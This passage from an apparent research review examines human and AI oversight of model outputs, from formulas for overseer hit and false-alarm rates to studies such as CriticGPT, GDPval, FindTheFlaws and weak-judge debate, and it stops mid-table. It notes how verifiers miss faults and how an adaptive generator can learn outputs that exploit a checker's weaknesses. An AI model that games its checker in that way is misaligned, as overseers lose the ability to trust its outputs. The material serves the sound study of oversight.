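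The damage rate in this experiment depended mostly on the model doing the revising. Flash-Lite as reviewer wrongly rejected 18 right answers. As solver, it kept its answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other 3. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, the final score would have been 43, below the 52 it got with no reviewer. So a low damage rate may mean only that the solver ignored the overseer's bad advice.

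A third reviewer, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 2 of 100 answers and changed none, so the final score of 52 came entirely from the solver.

### When overseers ask for a new draft

So far, someone has tried to fix each flagged draft. As the organiser's options showed, she could instead discard it and ask the model for new drafts until she accepts one. The repair and damage rates then no longer matter, because nobody edits anything, and the quality of the finished memo depends on the model and her verdicts.

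In each round, an acceptable draft gets through with probability 1 − f and a faulty one with probability 1 − h. The share of accepted work that is good is therefore

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

For Team A this is 0.45 divided by 0.55, or 82 percent, and for Team B it is 0.45 divided by 0.75, or 60 percent. With repair, Team B finished ahead, 67.5 to 59.5, so the ranking reverses even though the drafts and verdicts are the same.

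*Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is good by the chance of accepting a good draft, divided by the chance of accepting a bad one. Team A's drafts start at even odds. Its overseers accept 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, so accepted drafts have odds of 4.5 to 1. Team B's overseers accept 60 percent of the bad ones, so its odds improve only to 1.5 to 1. The multiplier depends only on the overseers, not on the quality of the model's drafts.

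Under this rule, a false alarm rejects a good draft and only adds the time needed to produce and check another. A miss is more serious because the faulty draft becomes the final artifact. Team A checks an average of 1.8 drafts per accepted memo, and Team B checks 1.3.

If the overseer has a limited number of attempts, the team's success rate also depends on what happens when she runs out. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) counts a task with no accepted answer as a failure, so the success rate is the chance that she accepts any answer multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right. With a single draft, both teams score 45 percent, below the model alone, because they reject some good drafts without replacing them. The reversal appears as soon as a second draft is allowed, with Team A scoring 65 percent and Team B 56.

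Tanveer's counts would reverse in the same way. When Flash-Lite reviewed itself, it accepted 41 answers, of which 34 (83 percent) were right. The reviewer gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 (71 percent) were right. If the rejected answers had been sent back for a completely new attempt, and the new attempts had been as good on average as the first, the self-reviewing set-up would have come out ahead. Tanveer did not run that experiment, so this is only a projection from the verdicts.

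The two invented teams should also handle flagged drafts differently. Team A repairs only a quarter of the drafts it flags, while a fresh draft is good half the time, so it should ask for new drafts. Team B repairs nine in ten, so it should keep editing. If each team uses its better method, Team A scores 82 and Team B scores 67.5.

Studies of code-writing models similarly find that the value of repair depends on how good the model is at it. Running a program can show whether it fails, so the verdict is much less of a problem, and the choice is between fixing the program and starting again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did better with blind new attempts than with repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared four models on short programming problems, and repair matched or beat new attempts for all but the smallest, which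 had 8 billion parameters. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair did not always beat fresh samples on the same budget for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

So a final-artifact grade reflects the overseers, the model and the rule for handling rejected drafts. A researcher who reports that Team B beats Team A has to add that the overseers edited the drafts, because Team A would be the better choice for a company that discards rejected drafts, or for anyone who keeps only accepted drafts to train a model on. A verdict grade applies under either rule, but a company that plans to edit drafts can't tell from that grade alone which team will produce better memos.

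### Why the mix of good and bad drafts matters

Team C's verdicts are correct 87.5 percent of the time and Team A's 85 percent, although Team A catches four times as large a share of the faults. Team C scores higher because 90 percent of its drafts are acceptable, and an overseer gets credit for every acceptable draft she leaves alone. Someone who accepted all of Team C's drafts without reading them would be correct 90 percent of the time, more often than the people who checked them.

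The share of correct verdicts is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h, so it changes with a even if the overseers don't change. If Team A's overseers kept their hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1 but received the stronger model's drafts, their accuracy would rise from 85 to 89 percent, but someone who accepted everything would score 90 percent. Checking is more accurate than blind acceptance only while the ratio of good drafts to bad ones is below h/f. For Team A, h/f is 8, so checking is more accurate only when fewer than about 89 percent of drafts are good.

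The oversight gain is positive only while the ratio of good drafts to bad ones is below hr divided by fk. For Team C's overseers this limit is 10, or about 91 percent good drafts. At 90 percent they still help very slightly, even though their verdicts are less accurate than blind acceptance, because every false alarm counts as a wrong verdict but only one in ten spoils a draft. If the model improved to 95 percent good drafts and the overseers worked as before, their editing would make the finished work worse.

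A study therefore needs to report the share of drafts that were good, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Readers can then work out the raw accuracy, the score for blind acceptance and the share of accepted work that is good for any other mix of drafts. The hit rate alone is not enough because a person who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

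That paper combines the two rates using signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. It converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position to get a score called d′ (d-prime). A score of zero means the overseer can't tell good drafts from bad. Team A scores 2.1, Team B 1.0 and Team C 0.8, so Team C's overseers rank last despite having the highest raw accuracy.

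Stronger models also make the hit rate harder to measure. Only about 10 of 100 drafts from Team C's model are faulty, and a hit rate based on 10 drafts is very rough. Researchers can plant errors to get more faulty drafts, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

### Limits of the formula

The formula treats every piece of work as either acceptable or not. An organiser who removes one of two serious faults from a memo gets no credit, and neither does one who makes an adequate memo excellent. The X-ray data have the same problem, because a clinician who corrects two of three wrong labels still fails the case. Grading on a scale would capture these improvements, but researchers would then have to decide how bad a draft must be before flagging it counts as a hit.

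The results for redrawing also depend on each new draft being an independent try. Suppose instead that the model always writes a good memo for half of the cases and always writes a bad one for the other half. Half of the drafts are still good, but redrawing never helps. On the cases where the model always fails, Team A rejects bad memos until it accepts one by mistake, so only 50 percent of its finished work is good overall, the same as for Team B. The 82 percent is the best case, and the true figure lies between 50 and 82 percent, depending on how often the model fails repeatedly on the same cases. Olympiad problems vary a lot in difficulty, so the projection from Tanveer's counts probably also overstates the benefit of redrawing.

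The problem gets worse if the model learns from each rejection. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) notes that a system that adjusts to past verdicts can end up searching for outputs that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A checker that is reliable on single drafts can then let through more and more bad ones. If the organiser tells the model why she rejected each memo, the next memo may be legally sounder, or it may only avoid the objections she knows how to make.

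The formula also holds each rate fixed, but in practice the rates affect each other. If Team B's overseers learned to notice subtler faults, they would probably repair fewer than nine in ten of them. The hit rate also depends on how many faults people expect to find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that human labellers missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. When only 10 percent of items were targets in one version of the experiment, individuals missed more than half of them. A stronger model makes faulty drafts rarer, so its overseers could become worse at catching them even if the faults were no harder to see.

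People may also check less because checking stops being worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures that another AI had drafted from company accounts. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the planted errors when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worth the time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that errors were more common, it checked more. An overseer who weighs her time the same way will check less as the model improves, and she will catch a smaller share of its errors.

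In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, and a better AI system can lower the quality of her work. In their illustration, she gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose that doing the task herself takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, and that she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Working alone, she is right 75 percent of the time, for an average net benefit of 3.5. Handing the task to an AI that is right 65 percent of the time is worth 3.1, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70 percent, handing over the task is worth 3.8, so she does that instead, and the share of her finished work that is right falls from 75 to 70 percent.

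## What do studies find when they grade the finished work?

The website study by Zhou and colleagues is the clearest free-form example of sandwiching so far. They graded both the finished documents and what the models wrote without talking to a user.

### Steering a website specification

Zhou and colleagues began with 37 test cases based on real websites. For each one, a language model wrote a hidden document listing what the site does, without technical details, to represent what the user really wants. The user opens with a vague request, such as wanting to build a recipe-sharing platform, and a strong model has to write the full requirements document. Another model split the hidden document into individual requirements, and the score is the share of these that the finished document meets.

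The method is a structured interview. The model divides the job into a tree of small topics under five headings, from the product overview to user experience design, and asks about each topic. The user only has to choose among options or rank them, and can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the model summarises the answers and adjusts the remaining topics. When no topics are left, it writes the document.

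Zhou and colleagues compared the interview with two simpler set-ups. In one, a coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex wrote the document from the opening request alone. In the other, the user and the model chatted freely first.

| Model that writes the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Plain chat | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
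| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The scores without conversation are a model-alone baseline, so the oversight gain from the interview was 0.189 with GPT-5, 0.090 with Gemini and 0.021 with Claude. With Claude and Gemini, plain chat did worse than no conversation. The 54 percent improvement that Zhou and colleagues advertise compares Gemini's interview score with its plain-chat score, the lowest score in the table. Compared with Gemini's coding tool, the improvement is 19 percent.

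The plain-chat score for GPT-5 also looks too low. Zhou and colleagues scored the five parts of each document separately. The interview beat plain chat by 0.077 to 0.128 on every part, yet its overall lead is 0.167. A simple average of the five parts gives plain chat 0.569, which would cut the lead to about 0.10. The comparison with Codex does not have this problem.

Zhou and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.5 build working websites from the documents and grade the sites. Sites built from the baseline documents scored 0.338, and sites built from the interview documents scored 0.656. Human judges also favoured the interview sites, but they gave the baseline sites a higher score than the model did, 0.453. The judges scored only sites that could be deployed, which may explain part of the difference.

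Models also simulated the user and graded the results. To check the grading, Zhou and colleagues had three models grade the same 80 cases, and each pair agreed on 87 to 90 percent of the judgments. Human annotators also read the requirements and called only 0.5 percent of them unreasonable. Neither check compares the judge model's grades with an expert's grades on the same documents, so all three models could make the same mistakes. Agreement was lower for the simulated user. When people read a hidden document and answered the interview question themselves, they agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, and the simulator agreed with them 68 percent of the time.

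Only one real person used the system, a non-expert whom Zhou and colleagues hired to steer GPT-5 through ten cases. The score rose as this person answered more questions. That result compares early and late stages of the same conversations, so it doesn't show how the person would have done with plain chat.

In one of these conversations, about a tool that monitors website loading speed, the model asked three questions and marked a recommended option for each. The person took the recommendation twice and chose "global coverage" for the third. The hidden document also called for a command-line tool and a way for other programs to fetch the data, and the finished document included neither.

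Zhou and colleagues did not record whether any user could recognise a bad specification. Users answered the questions before the document was written, so they never had to accept or reject it. The simulated user had also read the hidden document, so each answer revealed a little of its content. No model could guess all of that content from a one-sentence request. The whole rise from 0.481 to 0.670 may therefore come from the model learning what the user wanted, without the user catching any errors. Researchers could test this by giving users finished documents with some requirements removed or contradicted, and counting how many of the changes they notice.

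Oversight includes finding out what users want. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a specification gap, where users can't say precisely what they want, from a verification gap, where they can't check what they get, and their method is meant for the first. An organiser who wants repairs more than a lower rent has to make that clear before any memo can serve her. But whether a ruling concerns notice periods is a question of law, which an interview about her preferences won't answer. The method suits the website task unusually well because the right answer there is defined as what the user wants.

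Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model to ask the questions, using a reward that fell whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The average document score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. It reached 0.559 when they added rewards based on the hidden document.

### What older experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much larger body of graded work. It includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, so every experiment has a model-alone baseline. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, which date from January 2020 to June 2023 and nearly all predate today's language models.

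They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If lawyers mark memos out of 100 and the marks have a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.5 means that one group's memos scored about five marks lower on average than the other's. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Team against the better of the two | Team against people alone | Team against AI alone |
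|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

Vaccaro and colleagues define synergy as a team beating both the person and the AI working alone. On average the teams did not achieve it, although they clearly beat people alone. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, teams did worse on decision tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, and better on creation tasks, where they produced an open-ended response. The gain on creation tasks could be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

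The data can't show that overseers do more good when they can edit a draft than when they can only judge it, because the decision tasks weren't graded on verdicts either. In both groups, researchers scored the team's final submission, which was a choice or a number in decision tasks and a composed piece of work in creation tasks. The tasks also differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teamwork helps in creation tasks because they combine insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which machines do well.

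The contrast could also come from which partner was stronger. On creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but the better partner by only 0.19, so the person must have been the stronger partner in many of those experiments. AI systems often wrote poorly in those years. Teams whose human was stronger than the AI tended to do well on any task, and creation tasks may have had more such teams.

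One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the effect of relative strength. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73 percent, on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI's predictions, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI's predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

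Sandwiching experiments are designed to be cases in which the AI outperforms people when each works alone. In such cases, the average effect of involving people was −0.54. Bowman and colleagues' participants, who beat their model by about ten points, did much better than that average. So did the physical therapists in another experiment in the sample, by Lee and colleagues (2021). The therapists assessed patients correctly 75 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, but together they reached 93 percent. The therapists told the AI which features of a patient mattered and had it make a new assessment, rather than correcting its conclusions themselves. As in the website study, people improved the result by giving the model information before it answered.

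Berger, Burton and colleagues think the average is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), they reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

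With feedback, synergy averaged 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only people who can find out how often the explanations are wrong.

Berger and colleagues stress that the result is correlational, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 comparisons. Feedback is also of limited use for oversight, because when a model outperforms every expert, nobody can tell its overseer whether she was right. She could practise on older or easier cases with known answers, but it is not known whether the skill would carry over to harder ones.

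### Measuring a draft by its repairs

Translators have a way to grade a draft by how much repair it needs. In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a person corrects it. In 2006 Snover and colleagues proposed a measure of this work called HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. An editor changes the machine's text as little as possible until it reads fluently and has the right meaning. Then

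HTER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. The reference is usually the corrected text, so a score of 0 means the editor found nothing to fix.

Suppose a machine translates a sentence from a French lease, and two different systems make different mistakes.

| Machine's draft | Corrected text | Edits | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
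| The landlord may raise the rent without two months' written notice | The landlord may not raise the rent without two months' written notice | 1 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| The landlord may not to increase rent without a notice written of two months | The landlord may not increase the rent without written notice of two months | 4 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

The clumsy draft is nearly four times worse than the fluent one by this measure, although a tenant could safely rely on the clumsy draft, while the fluent one states the opposite of the law. The number of edits measures how much typing the repair took, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the error would have done.

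HTER also depends on the editor. Someone who can't read French would see nothing wrong with the fluent sentence and leave it alone, giving it a perfect score of 0. HTER therefore measures the draft's quality only if the editor finds every fault. A non-expert's edit count mostly reflects what she noticed, so in terms of the earlier formula, it mixes the draft's quality with her hit rate.

HTER is a kind of model-alone grade, calculated from the overseer's edits to the draft. It doesn't grade the finished text, which is assumed to be correct. That assumption is reasonable when the overseer is a professional translator, but unsafe for the overseers in a sandwiching experiment.

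Novices often leave faults in the AI drafts they edit. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices produced audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each wrote some from scratch and edited two kinds of AI draft, one generated from a bare instruction to describe the scene and the other by a system that followed professional guidelines. The better drafts saved time and effort, while people deleted and rewrote more of the worse ones.

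However, Do and colleagues found that subtle inaccuracies sometimes remained in the finished text, and that the draft's wording influenced what people wrote even when they changed it. They cite similar findings from translation, where fixing a poor draft can take more effort than translating from scratch and can lead the editor to keep flawed text. An editor who keeps most of a bad sentence makes few edits, so an edit count makes the draft look better than it was.

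Experience also affects how much people edit. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers had authors revise abstracts of scientific papers, and those with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts substantially more than others did. The researchers suggest that less experienced authors mistake fluent prose for good prose. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made little difference. Edit counts therefore depend partly on the editor, not only on the quality of the draft.

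A few post-editing studies avoid some of these problems by grading the work both before and after editing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* scored AI-written abstracts on five qualities before and after people edited them, so it has a model-alone baseline. Editing significantly changed two of the five scores, lowering agency and raising economy.

In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people edited AI-written summaries of online posts. The AI's own summaries scored 4.7 out of 7 and the edited ones 5.5, a clear oversight gain. But people who wrote their summaries without the AI scored 5.8. Starting from the AI's draft seems to have lowered quality, which the oversight gain alone would not reveal.

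### Professionals who review a model's work

In the studies above, most of the people editing or steering were not specialists. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the reviewer is an experienced professional. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without being told which was which. The deliverables included documents, spreadsheets, slides and diagrams.

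The comparisons give a baseline for models working alone. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39.0 percent in the figures Patwardhan and colleagues used to estimate the value of human review. Stronger models have since replaced both.

To estimate that value, they imagined a professional who asks a model for the work, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the task herself. The expected time is

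T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the review takes, w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the expert's, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task from scratch. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which brings the expected total to about 360 minutes, about 44 minutes less than H and a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speed-up rises to 1.39 times. GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, made the work slower with either a single attempt or repeated attempts. With a review this long, a single attempt saves time only if the model wins more than about 28 percent of the time.

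Nobody in the study redid a deliverable. The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts a deliverable exactly when it is better than the expert's, and that any work she redoes is good. In the terms used for Teams A and B, her hit rate and repair rate are both 1 and her false-alarm rate is 0. The formula therefore estimates only the time and assumes the quality of the finished work.

Assuming perfect verdicts is optimistic. The 109 minutes come from graders who compared the model's work with an expert's, and even then two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. A professional using the model would have only its work to judge.

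Mistakes in review would also make the estimate look better. If the reviewer wrongly accepted half of the GPT-5 deliverables that should have failed, she would redo fewer tasks, and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to about 1.7 times, while the quality of the finished work fell. The speed-up would be largest if she missed every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields.

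In another respect the formula is too strict, because it has the reviewer redo every deliverable that doesn't beat the expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the cases GPT-5 had lost, the most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. The experts rated about 29 percent of these cases as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic, so fewer than one in five of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. A professional who redid only those would finish in about three hours, less than half the time she would need alone. The estimated benefit of review therefore depends heavily on how good the work must be for the reviewer to accept it.

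Patwardhan and colleagues' study is relevant to the other oversight problem, how to make the best use of an expert's limited time. It is not a sandwiching experiment, because its reviewers could do the work themselves.

### Code that companies merge and revert

Software companies keep records that could serve as grades. A developer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, colleagues or automated tools review it, and the company merges it if they approve. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it.

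*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied these records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

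The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. AI-written changes were about 56 percent longer than others but equally likely to be merged. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

Meanwhile, people checked less of the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent.

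A merge records the reviewers' verdict rather than the quality of the finished work. If reviewers stop reading carefully, the merge rate will stay high whatever happens to the code. He and colleagues make the same point, and they consider reverts and later fixes more informative because lax review should increase both. Reverts and fixes are also verdicts, made later by people who happened to notice a problem, so they miss undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

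The study has no model-alone baseline, because nobody graded the AI's code before developers and reviewers worked on it. Comparing AI-written pull requests with others doesn't provide one, since people had worked on both kinds and developers may have given the AI the safer changes. The steady revert rate therefore doesn't show whether the oversight gain was large or small. Human review may still have been catching the faults that mattered, or it may have been adding so little that the company could cut it without much harm.

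*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, in data running to June 2026, people continued to review about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Reviewers were commenting less, though. Human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent on the rest. Reviewers may be missing more faults, or the code may have fewer faults to comment on. Telling which would require an independent grade of the same code.

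## What do studies find when they grade the overseer's verdicts?

To measure the hit rate of a company's code reviewers, researchers would need to know which changes were faulty. One way to get drafts with known faults is to ask people to plant the faults.

### Planted faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested how well people could find flaws in summaries. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, in up to a paragraph. For each question they collected one summary from an OpenAI model, an honest one from a hired labeller, and a misleading one in which the same labeller had hidden a flaw. Other labellers then listed every flaw they could find, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Half of them also saw eight criticisms written by the same OpenAI model, and could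 adopt or edit any of these.

Labellers found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with it. The people who had hidden the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73 percent of the unaided criticisms and 71 percent of the aided ones, so help barely changed the reliability of each criticism. But aided labellers made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

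The model's own summaries had no known hidden flaw to check verdicts against. Unaided labellers criticised 54 percent of them and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while aided labellers criticised 78 percent and rated them 4.9. The lower ratings may be fairer, or the model's suggestions may have led people to object to trivial faults. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and most of those the model suggested were about omissions, which any one-paragraph summary has. Without a reference grade, the measured share of faulty drafts depends on who reviews them and how closely.

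Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. They saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. They also measured the gap between how well models could tell good answers from bad and how well they could describe the flaws, and found that it did not close as models grew.

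McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. The drafts were ChatGPT's answers to programming requests, mostly short pieces of Python. In one set, contractors had inserted subtle bugs and described each as if they had caught it in review. In the other, the bugs were ChatGPT's own, and an earlier rater had spotted them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of such code. Contractors compared its critiques with those of other contractors, without knowing who had written which.

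The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, yet CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on bugs ChatGPT made itself. The second comparison is probably biased toward the human reviewers, because that set contains only bugs that a person had already noticed.

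Every program in both sets had a known bug, so the experiment can't give a false-alarm rate on acceptable programs. McAleese and colleagues instead checked whether each critique included nitpicks or bugs that did not exist, and CriticGPT's critiques did so much more often than human ones. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug but also more likely to include a false claim. CriticGPT has a setting that controls this tradeoff. Nobody knows which setting would be best for training a model on the resulting judgments, because finding out would take a separate training run at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

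CriticGPT also critiqued answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it objected, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Second raters without a critique lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6 percent of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

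### When the finished work is itself a verdict

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques with CriticGPT. The review form came prefilled with CriticGPT's critique, and contractors could keep, delete, reword or add comments. The resulting critique is unusual because it is both a verdict on a program and a final artifact that a person and a model wrote together. The grade of CriticGPT's unedited critique is the model-alone baseline.

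The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than the contractors' critiques.

The way contractors edited probably explains this. They often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, but they seldom reworded one or added their own. A contractor who correctly judges that a comment describes a nonexistent bug can completely fix that part of the critique by deleting the comment. But when the model has overlooked a bug, the contractor has to find it.

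The tenant organiser would have the same experience with her memo. She can delete an irrelevant ruling once she recognises it, but if the model left out the one ruling that would win her case, she has to know it exists to add it. The repair rate for a free-form draft therefore depends on whether the draft has material to remove or omissions to fill.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reviewer may correctly reject a faulty program but misidentify the bug, and a study that scores only acceptance and rejection will give her full credit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that research on scalable oversight had concentrated on whether judges reach correct binary decisions and paid far less attention to whether they find the real problem. They worry that a judge who is right for the wrong reasons may be relying on shortcuts that stop working on harder questions.

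To check a judge's reasons, researchers need long solutions in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of them, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban, along with some questions on US law. In the main medical set, language models made mistakes on exam questions, and experts described them. For graduate-level science questions, experts wrote flawed solutions. For mathematics-heavy questions, models wrote flawed versions on request. In the surgery, law and Lojban sets, experts assessed model-written answers sentence by sentence.

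Recchia and colleagues gave this material to eight language models. Each model had to label a solution, or a single sentence, as correct or flawed and identify any error. Another model then checked whether the identified error was the one the expert had described.

| Material | Share flawed | Label, best model | Label, human expert | Error found, best model | Error found, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
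| Medical exam answers | 72% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science solutions | 50% | 0.80 | not measured | 69% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 66% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Surgery answers, by sentence | 31% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban answers, by sentence | 62% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The label scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct items labeled "correct". A judge who called everything correct would score 0.44 on the medical answers, 0.67 on the science solutions and 0.81 on the surgery sentences, so the surgery score of 0.94 is less impressive than the same score would be on the medical answers. The "error found" columns give the percentage of flawed items whose error the judge identified, and can't be subtracted from the F1 scores.

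Models that label equally well may differ in how well they find errors. On the science solutions, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned labels about as well as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but it was clearly worse at identifying what was wrong. An experiment that recorded only labels would have missed this difference.

The hardest test used arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program but give a wrong reason. The best model identified the error in 40 percent of these arguments and human experts in 26 percent. Both models and people often missed subtle errors when they agreed with the conclusion. A binary verdict on the program would be correct in all of these cases, so grading it would not reveal the missed errors.

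However, grades for locating errors are noisier than grades for labels, because two competent people may describe the same fault differently or disagree about which mistake came first. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution and asked it for the first error. Its answer matched the solution writer's only 79 percent of the time, so a judge who understood a solution perfectly might still score well below 100 percent. The human figures for the medical answers come from a single clinician, and several clinicians together might have done better.

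All the judges in these tests worked alone. Researchers can use *FindTheFlaws* to test whether an oversight method helps people or weaker models find errors, but its own results don't show whether one does.

### Judges that check an objection and judges that repeat it

Even when a critic names the right error, the judge may not use it, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues saw in their logic puzzles. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal read transcripts to see what judges did with the criticism. A weaker model again judged a stronger model's programs and logic-puzzle solutions. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer, which defended the solution it had written. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the proposer.

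The table shows five pairs of models. The "alone" columns give the share of tasks each model solved by itself. The gain is the difference between debate and consultancy in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and for incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own, first under consultancy and then under debate.

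| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
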